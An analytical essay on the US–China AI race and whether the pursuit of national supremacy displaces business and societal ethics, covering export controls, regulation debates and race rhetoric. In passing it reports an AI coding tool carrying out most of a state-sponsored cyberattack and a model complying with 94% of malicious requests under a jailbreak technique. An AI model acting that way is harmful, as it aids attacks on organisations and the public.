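# The AI arms race and whether the pursuit of global supremacy overrides business and societal ethics

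## What the claim says and where it came from

The AI race is the contest to lead the world in artificial intelligence by having the most capable models, the chips that run them, the most customers and the best-equipped armed forces. The main contestants are the United States and China. Many writers on the race, some approving and some appalled, think it has produced its own ethic, in which keeping one's country ahead matters more than what companies owe their customers and staff or what a society wants for itself. A short name for that view is the ethics of global supremacy.

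One version of the claim appears in *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (Rainie, Anderson and Vogels, 2021), a canvassing of experts published in June 2021 by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and Elon University in North Carolina. The organisers asked technologists, business leaders, researchers and activists whether most AI systems would follow ethical principles focused primarily on the public good by 2030. Of 602 respondents, 68% said no. One recurring worry in their written explanations, which the organisers summed up by writing that ethics "takes a back seat", was that competition between China and the United States would matter more to the development of AI than any ethical issue.

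The 68% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The organisers emailed more than 10,000 people, encouraged them to share the link, and counted whoever answered. Because the sample was nonrandom, the figure describes only those respondents in the summer of 2020. It also doesn't measure worry about China. Many of the pessimists had a simpler reason. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, for example, expected no ethical AI because the companies building it want to make money. The subtitle of the organisers' announcement, Elon University's *New Pew/Imagining the Internet report raises concerns about artificial intelligence*, mentions profits and social control but not geopolitics. The organisers also partly prompted respondents to bring up rivalry by asking what concerned or excited them about "the global competition over AI systems".

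The 17 written answers that Rainie and colleagues printed under the theme of US–China competition are also milder than the heading above them. Ian Peter, an internet rights activist, did make the heading's point, that ethics was taking "a second-row seat behind trade and geopolitical interests". But Alf Rehn, who teaches innovation in Denmark, wrote only that a Chinese ethical AI might work differently from a British one, without either being better. The linguist Marita Prandoni expected ethical uses to dominate. None of the printed answers contains the phrase "ethics of global supremacy", though the futurist Amy Webb thought China was quickly ascending to "global supremacy".

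Elsewhere in the report, the technology writer Alexandra Samuel gives the most useful answer, a mechanism that could be checked. She said national rules could stop companies from putting profit before people, but without international agreements, each government will worry too much about handicapping its own country's businesses to pass such rules.

### How the language spread

People talked about an AI arms race before any government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI, and they often did so to prevent one. In July 2015, for example, a large group of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter warning against an arms race in autonomous weapons.

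Two statements in 2017 changed the tone. In July China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. The council wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also set goals for laws, ethical norms and safety assessment on the same timetable, which suggests it was not only a bid for supremacy.

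Then, on 1 September, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He added that nobody should hold a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it came first, but quotations usually omit this. Russia was not a leading developer of AI, so the remark is better evidence of what a head of state thought leading in AI would bring than of any actual AI programme. The remark still spread, and three days later Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that national competition for AI superiority would be the most likely cause of a third world war.

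By 2019, the AI arms race was a topic in the literature on AI ethics. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Thilo Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 sets of guidelines, including the Beijing AI Principles and those from the European Commission and Google, and asked whether they changed what anyone did. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of them, while military use and the AI arms race appeared in seven.

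Hagendorff then contrasted the guidelines' ideals with the race. China, the United States and Europe kept comparing themselves with one another, and fear of inferiority had become a main motive for research. In military terms, the fear was that a team that fails to keep pace will lose to one with better weapons. People who think this way start to treat ethical considerations as impediments and may remove them altogether. The race therefore stood "in stark contrast" to projects such as AI4People, a framework for AI that benefits society, and to the many AI researchers who had signed a letter asking for prosocial uses. Hagendorff thought the race would do damage whether it was "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

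That last point seems right, since a laboratory director who believes in a race will hurry whether or not there is one. But Hagendorff only argued for it, and gave no case in which fear of a rival country led anyone to remove a particular safeguard. The paper has stronger evidence that ethics guidelines had little effect in the first place. In a 2018 experiment, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers worked through ethical dilemmas. Some had seen their profession's code of ethics and some had not, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Hagendorff attributed the weakness of the guidelines largely to money and speed. If they had so little effect to begin with, the race cannot have weakened them much. Anyone who thinks the race has displaced business ethics needs to identify a commitment that was working beforehand.

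The language of an AI race has since spread well beyond ethicists. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, likened the US–China contest to both the nuclear arms race and the space race, and complained that experts often miss the moral and civilisational questions at stake. Three months later the White House titled its AI action plan *Winning the Race*.

### What kind of race

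An arms race is a contest in which rival states build up military power in response to each other. Two countries that rearm at the same time, each for its own reasons, are not in an arms race. An arms race developed between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, a battleship that made older ones obsolete, and Germany started building the same type. When Germany sped up, Britain ordered eight in a single year.

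An arms race can begin even if neither side wants a war. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another and provoke a response that leaves both less safe. Missile defence is the usual example. A missile shield harms nobody by itself, but a country without one has to wonder whether its own deterrent still works, because a shielded enemy could strike first and survive the retaliation. The obvious response is to build more missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union foresaw this and limited such shields by treaty in 1972. The same dilemma could arise with AI if a government trained a model to find security holes in its power grid's software, only so that it could fix them, and a neighbouring country noticed that the model would find the holes in its grid too.

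How much a state should fear losing an AI race depends on what the winner would gain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A state would have one if, say, its AI could disable every other country's nuclear forces before anyone launched. This is a high bar. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on eastern Europe. The monopoly did not give the United States a decisive advantage, or at least not one it was able and willing to use.

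Much of what is called the AI race is not an arms race in this sense. A company that sells a chatbot in Brazil takes customers from its competitors, but it does not make any country less safe, and its buyers are presumably better off. A company can also do very well in second place. Competing companies trade with one another, while rivals building battleships generally do not. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) counts two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The distinction matters when assigning blame. If an American laboratory skips a safety test to beat another American laboratory to market, that is a familiar failure of business ethics unrelated to the pursuit of global supremacy.

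Military and commercial competition in AI overlap, most of all in chips. The same processors can train a shopping recommender and a system that picks military targets, so a government that fears its rival's army has a reason to care about its rival's cloud-computing companies. Prestige makes the two even harder to separate. The United States treated reaching the Moon first as a matter of national importance, even though landing there did not in itself make Americans safer.

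### Does it override, or should it?

"Supremacy overrides ethics" can mean that governments and companies do set other duties aside to stay ahead, or that they ought to. Ian Peter was making the factual claim, and disapproved of what he described. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, came closer to the moral claim in the same canvassing. Castro wanted the United States to concentrate on global AI leadership, together with European and Asian allies, so that they could champion democratic values, and warned that China would use a win to dominate other countries. But Castro did not say that other duties should give way, and presented leadership as the means of protecting them.

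The factual claim and the moral claim could each be true without the other. Companies might be abandoning safety promises out of national rivalry and be wrong to do so. Or it might be right to put the country first, even though most companies focus on winning customers and barely think about China. Supporting the factual claim requires showing that a company dropped a commitment because of competition with another country, rather than the ordinary wish for revenue. No number of such cases would establish the moral claim, which requires reasons to think both that losing would be terrible and that giving up the other duty would prevent the loss.

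A prediction that rivals will build AI can easily become an argument for building it. Brad Templeton, a former chair of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the organisers that relinquishing AI is not an option, because rivals will build it anyway: "you can only pick a world where you have it or not." This may well be correct as a forecast, but to make it a reason to build, somebody still has to show that a world in which both sides have the technology is better than a world in which only one does. It also gives no reason to build without safeguards. Treating the forecast as a reason can also be convenient. Charles Ess, a media scholar in Oslo, predicted that Silicon Valley would invoke China to fend off regulation.

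"Override" is also a strong word. Few people deny that national security sometimes outweighs privacy or a company's scruples. Someone who holds the ethics of global supremacy believes that staying ahead outweighs such concerns whenever they conflict. That person is still acting on a moral view, in which falling behind is wrong and a colleague who insists on a safety test is failing in a duty. This differs from ethics taking a back seat, where people know what they ought to do and neglect it.

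### A company and its limit

A real case with a hypothetical ending shows how the three kinds of ethics diverge. In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest in 2018. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Suppose the department now asks Google to drop that limit.

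Business ethics covers the duties a company accepts towards customers, staff and the public, including limits on what it will build or sell. Here those duties weigh against agreeing, since some engineers stayed because of the promise and some customers may have relied on it.

Societal ethics, the values a society protects through law and public debate, is harder to judge. If citizens want a human being to approve every strike, the company's limit may serve them. But the request comes from an elected government, and many people would say executives shouldn't veto lawful defence policy. Cliff Lynch, who directed a coalition of research libraries and universities, observed in the Pew canvassing that military systems operate under "alternative ethical norms" such as the laws of war. Society makes those norms too, so a company can keep its promises to its staff and still conflict with society's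 values.

Under the ethics of global supremacy, all that matters is whether the limit slows the country down relative to its rival. If it does, the limit should be dropped, whatever managers told the engineers and whatever voters think. If it does not, perhaps because the software is too unreliable to use in a war, even a committed believer in supremacy has no reason to object to it. Whether staying ahead conflicts with doing right therefore has to be established case by case.

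Even then, the outcome may not reveal the motive. Hagendorff cites Google's withdrawal from Maven as a departure from purely economic behaviour, but notes that a company also fears for its reputation, so the withdrawal can be explained economically too. Similarly, a company that drops its limit may be motivated by competition with China or by the size of the contract.

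## The case that staying ahead is a moral duty

People who want to put national leadership first seldom say that ethics should give way to it. They argue that letting a dictatorship overtake your country in AI would itself be wrong, as it would be wrong for a government to disband its army beside a hostile neighbour. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever leads in it great economic and military power.
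2. Somebody will hold that power, because no country can stop the others from building AI by declining to build it.
3. The world would be far worse off if a repressive rival held it.
4. A country that is ahead now can stay ahead if it tries, at a cost much smaller than the harm of losing.
5. So falling behind, through neglect or through scruples about smaller matters, is a moral failure.

The fourth premise often goes unstated, but the conclusion depends on it, since nobody is to blame for losing a contest they could not have won. It is also where the argument's supporters disagree. Some think a country stays ahead by building fast and selling everywhere, while others think it does so by keeping advanced chips from its rival, and that it should use part of the resulting lead to make AI safe.

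The boldest case for the first premise is in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. If a data centre could do the work of 100 million geniuses, a government could put 10 million of them on military strategy, 10 million on making drones and 10 million on weapons research, and still have most of them left. Amodei thinks a country even three years behind might then resemble medieval swordsmen facing American marines of the Second World War. Nobody can check this in advance, but the premise doesn't depend on so large an advantage. Radar and codebreaking, for example, mattered a great deal in the Second World War without making either side invincible.

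The second premise is Brad Templeton's forecast in the Pew canvassing. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, put it as "AI is coming whether you like it or not" in *We Must Do Both*, the committee's summary of two public appearances.

The third premise gives a reason to care who wins, and its best defence is in Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026). Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and punishment, and those people can refuse. Powerful AI might do the work without them. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. If repression no longer needs willing enforcers, a population might never escape it, so this loss could be more lasting than most defeats in history. The premise requires only that the American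 government be better than the alternative. Amodei also worries about abuse at home and wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

Some supporters extend the duty from governments to companies. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that AI companies "have a responsibility to put America's national security first". In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) explained that Anthropic had acted on this in September, when it stopped serving any company majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever that company operated. He said the policy put national security ahead of near-term profit, and regretted that it shut out well-meaning Chinese entrepreneurs. This comes close to making global supremacy a rule of business, since Anthropic turned away blameless customers because of who owned them.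 Its motives may have been mixed, because the policy also kept its product from firms that might copy it.

### Winning by speed

The fullest statement of the case for speed is *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. In its introduction, David Sacks, then the president's special adviser on AI, and two other officials wrote that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" and had to win it as it had won the space race. They argued that size matters as well as quality, because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards.

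The argument is roughly that technical standards last once adopted. If a hospital in Nairobi builds its records system on an American model, its programmers learn American tools and will probably use them for the next system too. American rules about privacy and speech may then come with the software. If the hospital starts with a Chinese model, China gains the same advantage.

Most of the plan's policies follow from this. The administration wanted to repeal rules that slow AI development and steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome ones. It also wanted to sell a complete package of American chips, models and applications to every country willing to join an American alliance. Vice President JD Vance had already made this case abroad, at a summit in Paris in February 2025. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he promised to keep American AI the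 "gold standard" worldwide and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In the speech's best-known line, he said nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". The Spectator put that line at the head of its transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

Cruz has turned the case into a bill, the SANDBOX Act. As he describes it in *Will AI's Future be American?*, a developer could ask for a waiver of up to two years from a federal rule that obstructs it, but would still have to limit risks to health and consumers and report incidents. His main evidence for light regulation is the internet. In 1993, he says, the American and European economies were about the same size, and now the American one is more than 50% larger because Europe chose heavy regulation and lost its technology industry. But he also names shale oil and gas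 as the other big cause. He doesn't separate the two effects, so the comparison doesn't establish that light regulation is why America pulled ahead.

The sharpest argument over regulation took place in August 2026. Anthropic had proposed in June letting the government block the release of frontier models, the most capable general models of the day, if they failed independent safety tests. Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other three risks.

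Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser but still co-chaired the president's science council, called this "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long queues. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Sacks expected models to wait in line for approval, which would "handicap the U.S. relative to China". Sacks also accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules so expensive that only Anthropic could easily comply with them. Amodei answered that the company tries to design rules that slow the largest developers and exempt small ones, and that regulation can help or harm depending on its content.

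Kahn sided with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and has more than 3,000 of them, that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that America won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material closely. The restaurant example doesn't really answer Sacks's point, because no foreign rival gains when a San Francisco café waits for its licence. The nuclear example does, because America had a rival in the Soviet Union and still won.

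It also matters how much delay a regulator would cause. In June 2026 Sacks said that "every month counts" because the United States was only six to nine months ahead, as Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* reported. If a test takes one month, every American model comes out a month later, but the lead shrinks by only one month in total, not by another month with each new model, unless developers stop work while they wait. Sacks's argument depends on the queues for testing being long or continuing to lengthen. That could happen, but it is as much a reason to set deadlines for the regulator as to have no regulator.

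It is also unclear whether American regulation explains China's progress so far. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Sacks cited the model's strength as a reason for "permissionless innovation", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China was closing the gap, but not because America had too many rules. No federal approval regime was in place, so one could hardly have slowed American companies down.

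Sacks's view of the technology makes the urgency harder to explain. In August 2025 he wrote that predictions of a "rapid take-off" to AGI (AI that matches people at most mental work) had been wrong. In the post, which the blog New Savanna reprinted in *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025), he noted that leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. If so, a country that falls behind can catch up within six months, and it loses some customers in the meantime but not its freedom. A defender would say that customers matter because early sales set the standards. But that is a smaller stake than the one Cruz describes in his speeches, in which a Chinese victory makes AI "a tool for global surveillance and control".

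### A lead to spend on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the other version of the case in June 2024 with a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could follow soon after. A lead of a year or two might then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. But he also thought nobody yet knew how to make such systems reliably do what their developers intend, a problem known as alignment.

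Aschenbrenner's answer was to use part of the lead for safety work, which he called "cashing in" that part. A country two years ahead can stop for six months at the most dangerous stage, put its researchers to work on alignment, and still be a year and a half ahead, while a country two months ahead cannot stop at all. This gives people who worry about AI safety a reason to want their side well in front. It also explains why he put so much weight on security at the laboratories, because a rival that steals a finished model wipes out the lead at once.

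Whoever holds the lead would have to choose to slow down. Anyone who fears a rival enough to build a two-year lead will probably be reluctant to give up six months of it, and will never be sure how large the lead is. But Amodei called in September 2026 for developers to pace their work, so the idea has at least one important supporter who could act on it.

Anthropic's May paper is the most detailed recent version of this argument. The company expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes two scenarios for its arrival. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies have time to set the rules. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China is adopting them faster, and cheap Chinese data centres serve much of the developing world. Anthropic says a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper testing and make governments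 afraid to regulate. It also dislikes the word "race", because there is no finish line where one side wins for good.

What separates the two futures, in Anthropic's view, is computing power. It cites three kinds of estimate:

- Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.
- If the United States tightens its restrictions, it will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.
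- American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

The Huawei figures look more dramatic than the rest because they compare only what two companies make. They leave out the Google and Amazon chips that would widen the American lead, and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad. The 11-fold figure is closer to what matters, but it describes a policy that the government has not fully adopted. If the gap in computing power is so large while the models are only months apart, either chips matter less than Anthropic thinks or Chinese laboratories are making up the difference in some other way. Anthropic thinks they are making it up through chip smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

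Amodei's larger plan is a coalition of democracies that share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries and coordinate their safety rules. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. This is a kinder aim than dominance, though the two might at first look the same to a country outside the coalition.

### Whether to sell chips to China

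The two versions conflict over export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced technology abroad. The first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China, and the Biden administration restricted the chips themselves in October 2022. The 2025 Action Plan called for tighter enforcement. Its later chapters, which the policy archive AGORA reprints as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), propose using location checks to ensure that advanced chips are not in "countries of concern".

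On 2 December 2025, Chhabra urged senators to keep denying China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind the company's best. He said selling it would be a mistake on the scale of admitting China to the World Trade Organization. Six days later, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Early in 2026, China reportedly allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy them, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*.

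The argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China is that Chinese engineers who use them write software for them. That leaves Huawei with fewer customers and less money to improve its products, while Nvidia has more of both. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chhabra replied that Beijing accepts other countries' dependence on China but won't tolerate depending on them, and will buy American chips only until its own are good enough. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that access to the restricted chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference, and who dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's efforts to make its own.

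Both arguments could be right, but over different periods. Extra chips help Chinese laboratories as soon as they are installed, whereas any damage to Huawei would take years to show. Much of the disagreement over chip sales is therefore about how soon AGI will arrive. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2028 should want to stop the sales, while someone who expects a long commercial contest has some reason to allow them.

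| | Speed and dominance | Protected democratic lead |
|---|---|---|
| What winning means | The largest AI ecosystem; the world runs on American technology | Models 12–24 months ahead; democracies set the rules |
| Chip sales to China | Divided: stricter enforcement in the 2025 plan, but H200 sales allowed that December | Opposed; would also close off smuggling and rented foreign data centres |
| Regulation at home | Light: existing law, waivers, no approval agency | Independent tests of frontier models, with power to block a release |
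| Imminent AGI | Not required; Sacks rejected a rapid take-off in 2025 | Central: plausible by 2027 for Aschenbrenner, 2028 for Anthropic |

The people in the right-hand column disagree on some points. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over the most advanced work in a national project, while Amodei wants private companies to continue it under supervision. People in the left-hand column also attack those in the right. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, wrote in The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers* that Anthropic was presenting its commercial interest as national security. More usefully, he argued that a model with 80% of the best model's ability at 20% of its cost will win more customers, so a country could have the best AI and still lose the world market.

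### Ethics on both sides

Neither camp thinks it is abandoning ethics. The White House promised "a new golden age of human flourishing" and put American workers at the centre of its plan, which also includes research into how models work and screening against engineered diseases. In the White House's accompanying announcement, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Sacks spoke of avoiding "Orwellian uses of AI". Cruz wants the world's AI to rest on liberty, human dignity and the rule of law, and wrote a law that makes platforms take down fake intimate images. On safety, Sacks wants developers to answer for the harm they do. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he would rather leave that to product liability, under which injured people can sue, than to an approval regime.

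All of these people present leadership as a way of protecting other values, as Daniel Castro did in the Pew canvassing. Putting global supremacy above those values is a further step, and the test of who takes it is what each would give up some of the lead for. Aschenbrenner and Amodei would do so for safety. Sacks objected to a regulator, arguing that it would reduce the lead, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called winning "non-negotiable" when the plan came out. Taken literally, that means nothing could outweigh winning, though politicians often use the word loosely. Whether this reasoning would justify overriding other duties, even if its premises were true, is a separate moral question.

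### Ding's seven objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, responded to Anthropic's paper two weeks after it appeared with *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI. He compared the company to a church and questioned seven of its assumptions, most of which concern whether a small lead in models would matter as much as Anthropic thinks.

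Ding questions the deadline first, saying he has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and by May 2026 his company, Anthropic, was writing about 2028. A defender can reply that the forecast slipped by only a year or so in sixteen months, and that AI made progress in that time. For example, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws, helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A defender can also say that even a modest chance of AGI by 2028 justifies preparing for it. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because preparing can have drawbacks. Ding points out that if AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, export controls may mainly lead China to learn to make its own chips.

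The second assumption is that new abilities will reach armies in weeks, but the more than ten general-purpose technologies Ding has studied spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. Even a three-person team at OpenAI had to reorganise its work when it had AI write all its code, and for a time it spent every Friday cleaning up the results.

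Cyberattacks are the best counterexample. Chhabra described a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's own coding tool in 2025 to attack about 30 organisations. The AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and no army had to reorganise. But the example is also awkward for Anthropic, because being ahead did not stop a Chinese group from using an American model.

Third, Ding doubts that China would make better use of equally good models. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China's military uses civilian technology less efficiently than America's does. Defenders usually respond by pointing to manufacturing. Chhabra credits China with more than twice America's manufacturing and defence industrial base, and over 200 times its shipbuilding capacity. That capacity would help China build drones designed by AI, but it would do little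 for an insurance company that has not moved its files to the cloud. On adoption across the whole economy, Ding seems to have the better evidence.

Ding also rejects the choice between two futures. People once expected the internet to spread democracy, and he thinks Anthropic repeats the mistake in reverse when it expects Chinese AI to spread dictatorship. The technology also doesn't divide neatly into American and Chinese. Perplexity, an American search company, offers its subscribers a Chinese model. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that Sacks has made a similar point about American start-ups that build on Chinese open models. Anthropic can fairly answer that it called its scenarios hypothetical and wrote them to show what policy could change. It can also say that the internet helped both police and protesters, and that AI would be different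 if it let a government do without police. But Chinese AI would then be dangerous mainly where a government already wants to repress its people, and such a government might be able to do so with an American model too.

Ding partly accepts the fifth assumption, Anthropic's claim that the Communist Party would have had first use of Mythos if a Chinese laboratory had built it first. Ding agrees that China's rules on reporting software flaws might have required something like that, but finds them vague, doubts that the ministry could handle the volume of reports, and is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders. The case for staying ahead doesn't depend on those rules, because China's national intelligence law already lets the state demand cooperation from companies. Ding's doubt about whether AI favors attackers is harder to answer, since Firefox's makers used Mythos to fix security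 flaws.

In his sixth objection, Ding warns that broad language about "distillation attacks" could hurt American developers, and notes that Anthropic had recently paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it pirated half a million books. Even if Anthropic is being hypocritical, that has no bearing on whether Chinese laboratories depend on American models. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said that they use distillation as a shortcut, and Ding does not contradict this.

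The last assumption matters most to anyone who wants a lead for the sake of safety. Anthropic says a close race discourages responsible behaviour. It notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead makes the world safer, and thinks tighter chip controls will make China less willing to cooperate on safety. He accepts that the controls may be worth it, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge this drawback.

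Anthropic answers that Beijing will bargain more seriously with a country that is well ahead. It may, but a government that believes its rival wants a permanent lead may try to catch up instead. The DeepSeek figures don't settle the matter. They show that a Chinese company was careless, but evidence that American companies grow more careful as their lead grows would require one of them to get well ahead and then slow down.

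## The case that the race is a story that serves its tellers

Ding accepts that the United States and China compete over AI, but doubts that a small lead would decide much. Other critics think the race for lasting dominance is itself largely a story that Americans tell, and that many of those who tell it have gained contracts, investment or lighter regulation from it. If they are right, a company that drops a safety test to keep America ahead may be doing so for nothing.

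The argument began in a milder form in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which separated the risks of race rhetoric from the risks of an actual race. Rhetoric can do harm even if nobody is racing, because people who believe they are in a race have less patience for safety work and foreign colleagues. An actual race adds pressure to cut corners and raises the chance of armed conflict. Hagendorff drew on this paper when he warned about the race.

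Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the race rhetoric partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh went much further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens, Alfour and colleagues, 2025), he writes that the story of the United States and China racing to dominate the world "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He argues that nobody can race alone, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. In his view, the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

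He could consistently see real shifts in strategy in 2018 and a fiction from the start in 2025 if the fiction is a narrower claim. China had said it wanted to lead in AI, but not that it wanted to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes him as saying that this second story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Other critics make the same distinction. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin calls the competition real and questions only whether it has a finish line that gives the winner a permanent advantage.

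### What the tellers asked for

Race framing means presenting AI policy as a contest that one country must win. *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces how companies used it, and one of the four retold much of their account in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In that article, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called the method an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The results were more mixed than her remark suggests.

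In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He wanted Congress to leave companies room to innovate in areas such as facial recognition, and warned that the United States would otherwise fall behind Chinese companies. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. Congress passed no general privacy law in the years that followed, though its members were also divided over whether a federal law should override state ones. Federal regulators still fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, and in 2021 the company shut down its own facial recognition system, citing public concern.

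Defence contractors and some officials asked for more money for AI, though not all of those officials thought the race had begun. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) recounts that Michael Griffin, then a senior Pentagon official, called for more investment in 2018 while conceding of an AI arms race that "we're not yet in it". Alex Karp, head of the data-analysis company Palantir, said that either America would own AI or China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Both companies wanted the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and its annual request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. According to Transformer, Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022 and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

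It is harder to show that the warnings produced the contracts. Scale got its deal more than a year before Wang testified in July 2023. Palantir's $10 billion is the most the Army can spend under a 2025 agreement that combined many existing contracts, and the Army may spend much less.

The National Security Commission on AI had more success. Congress created it, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and people from the industry held many of its seats. In 2021 the commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration granted the last request in October 2022 and also restricted advanced chips. Jason Matheny,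 who had served on the commission, and Tarun Chhabra, who is now at Anthropic, were among those who worked on the controls. The Pentagon's budget request for AI grew, but by far less than fivefold.

In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians that a state bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His stated reason differed from the website's argument. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

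OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its March 2025 comments on the White House's coming AI Action Plan, and at least once in support of every proposal. The company wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and freedom to train models on copyrighted work. The plan, published in July, included much of the first two but left out copyright, although President Trump sided with the AI companies on that point when he launched it. OpenAI can't take sole credit for the proposals that were adopted, since other companies had asked for similar things from an administration that already disliked regulation.

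The newest method is to spend on elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums to influence voters). It raised over $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs and also funds the American Edge Project, whose chief executive says a patchwork of state AI laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. The Congress elected in November 2026 does not sit until January, so it is too early to know which laws this spending will help pass or block.

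### From fewer rules to public money

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, sees a change in what these companies asked for. From the mid-2010s they mostly invoked China to resist rules, including a federal data protection law, antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. In the two years before AI Now wrote in 2025, the framing also came to support direct investment, subsidies and export controls. AI Now calls this the "AI arms race 2.0". It worries that a company the government treats as a strategic asset becomes too important to fail, and that anyone who tries to hold it to account appears to be harming the country.

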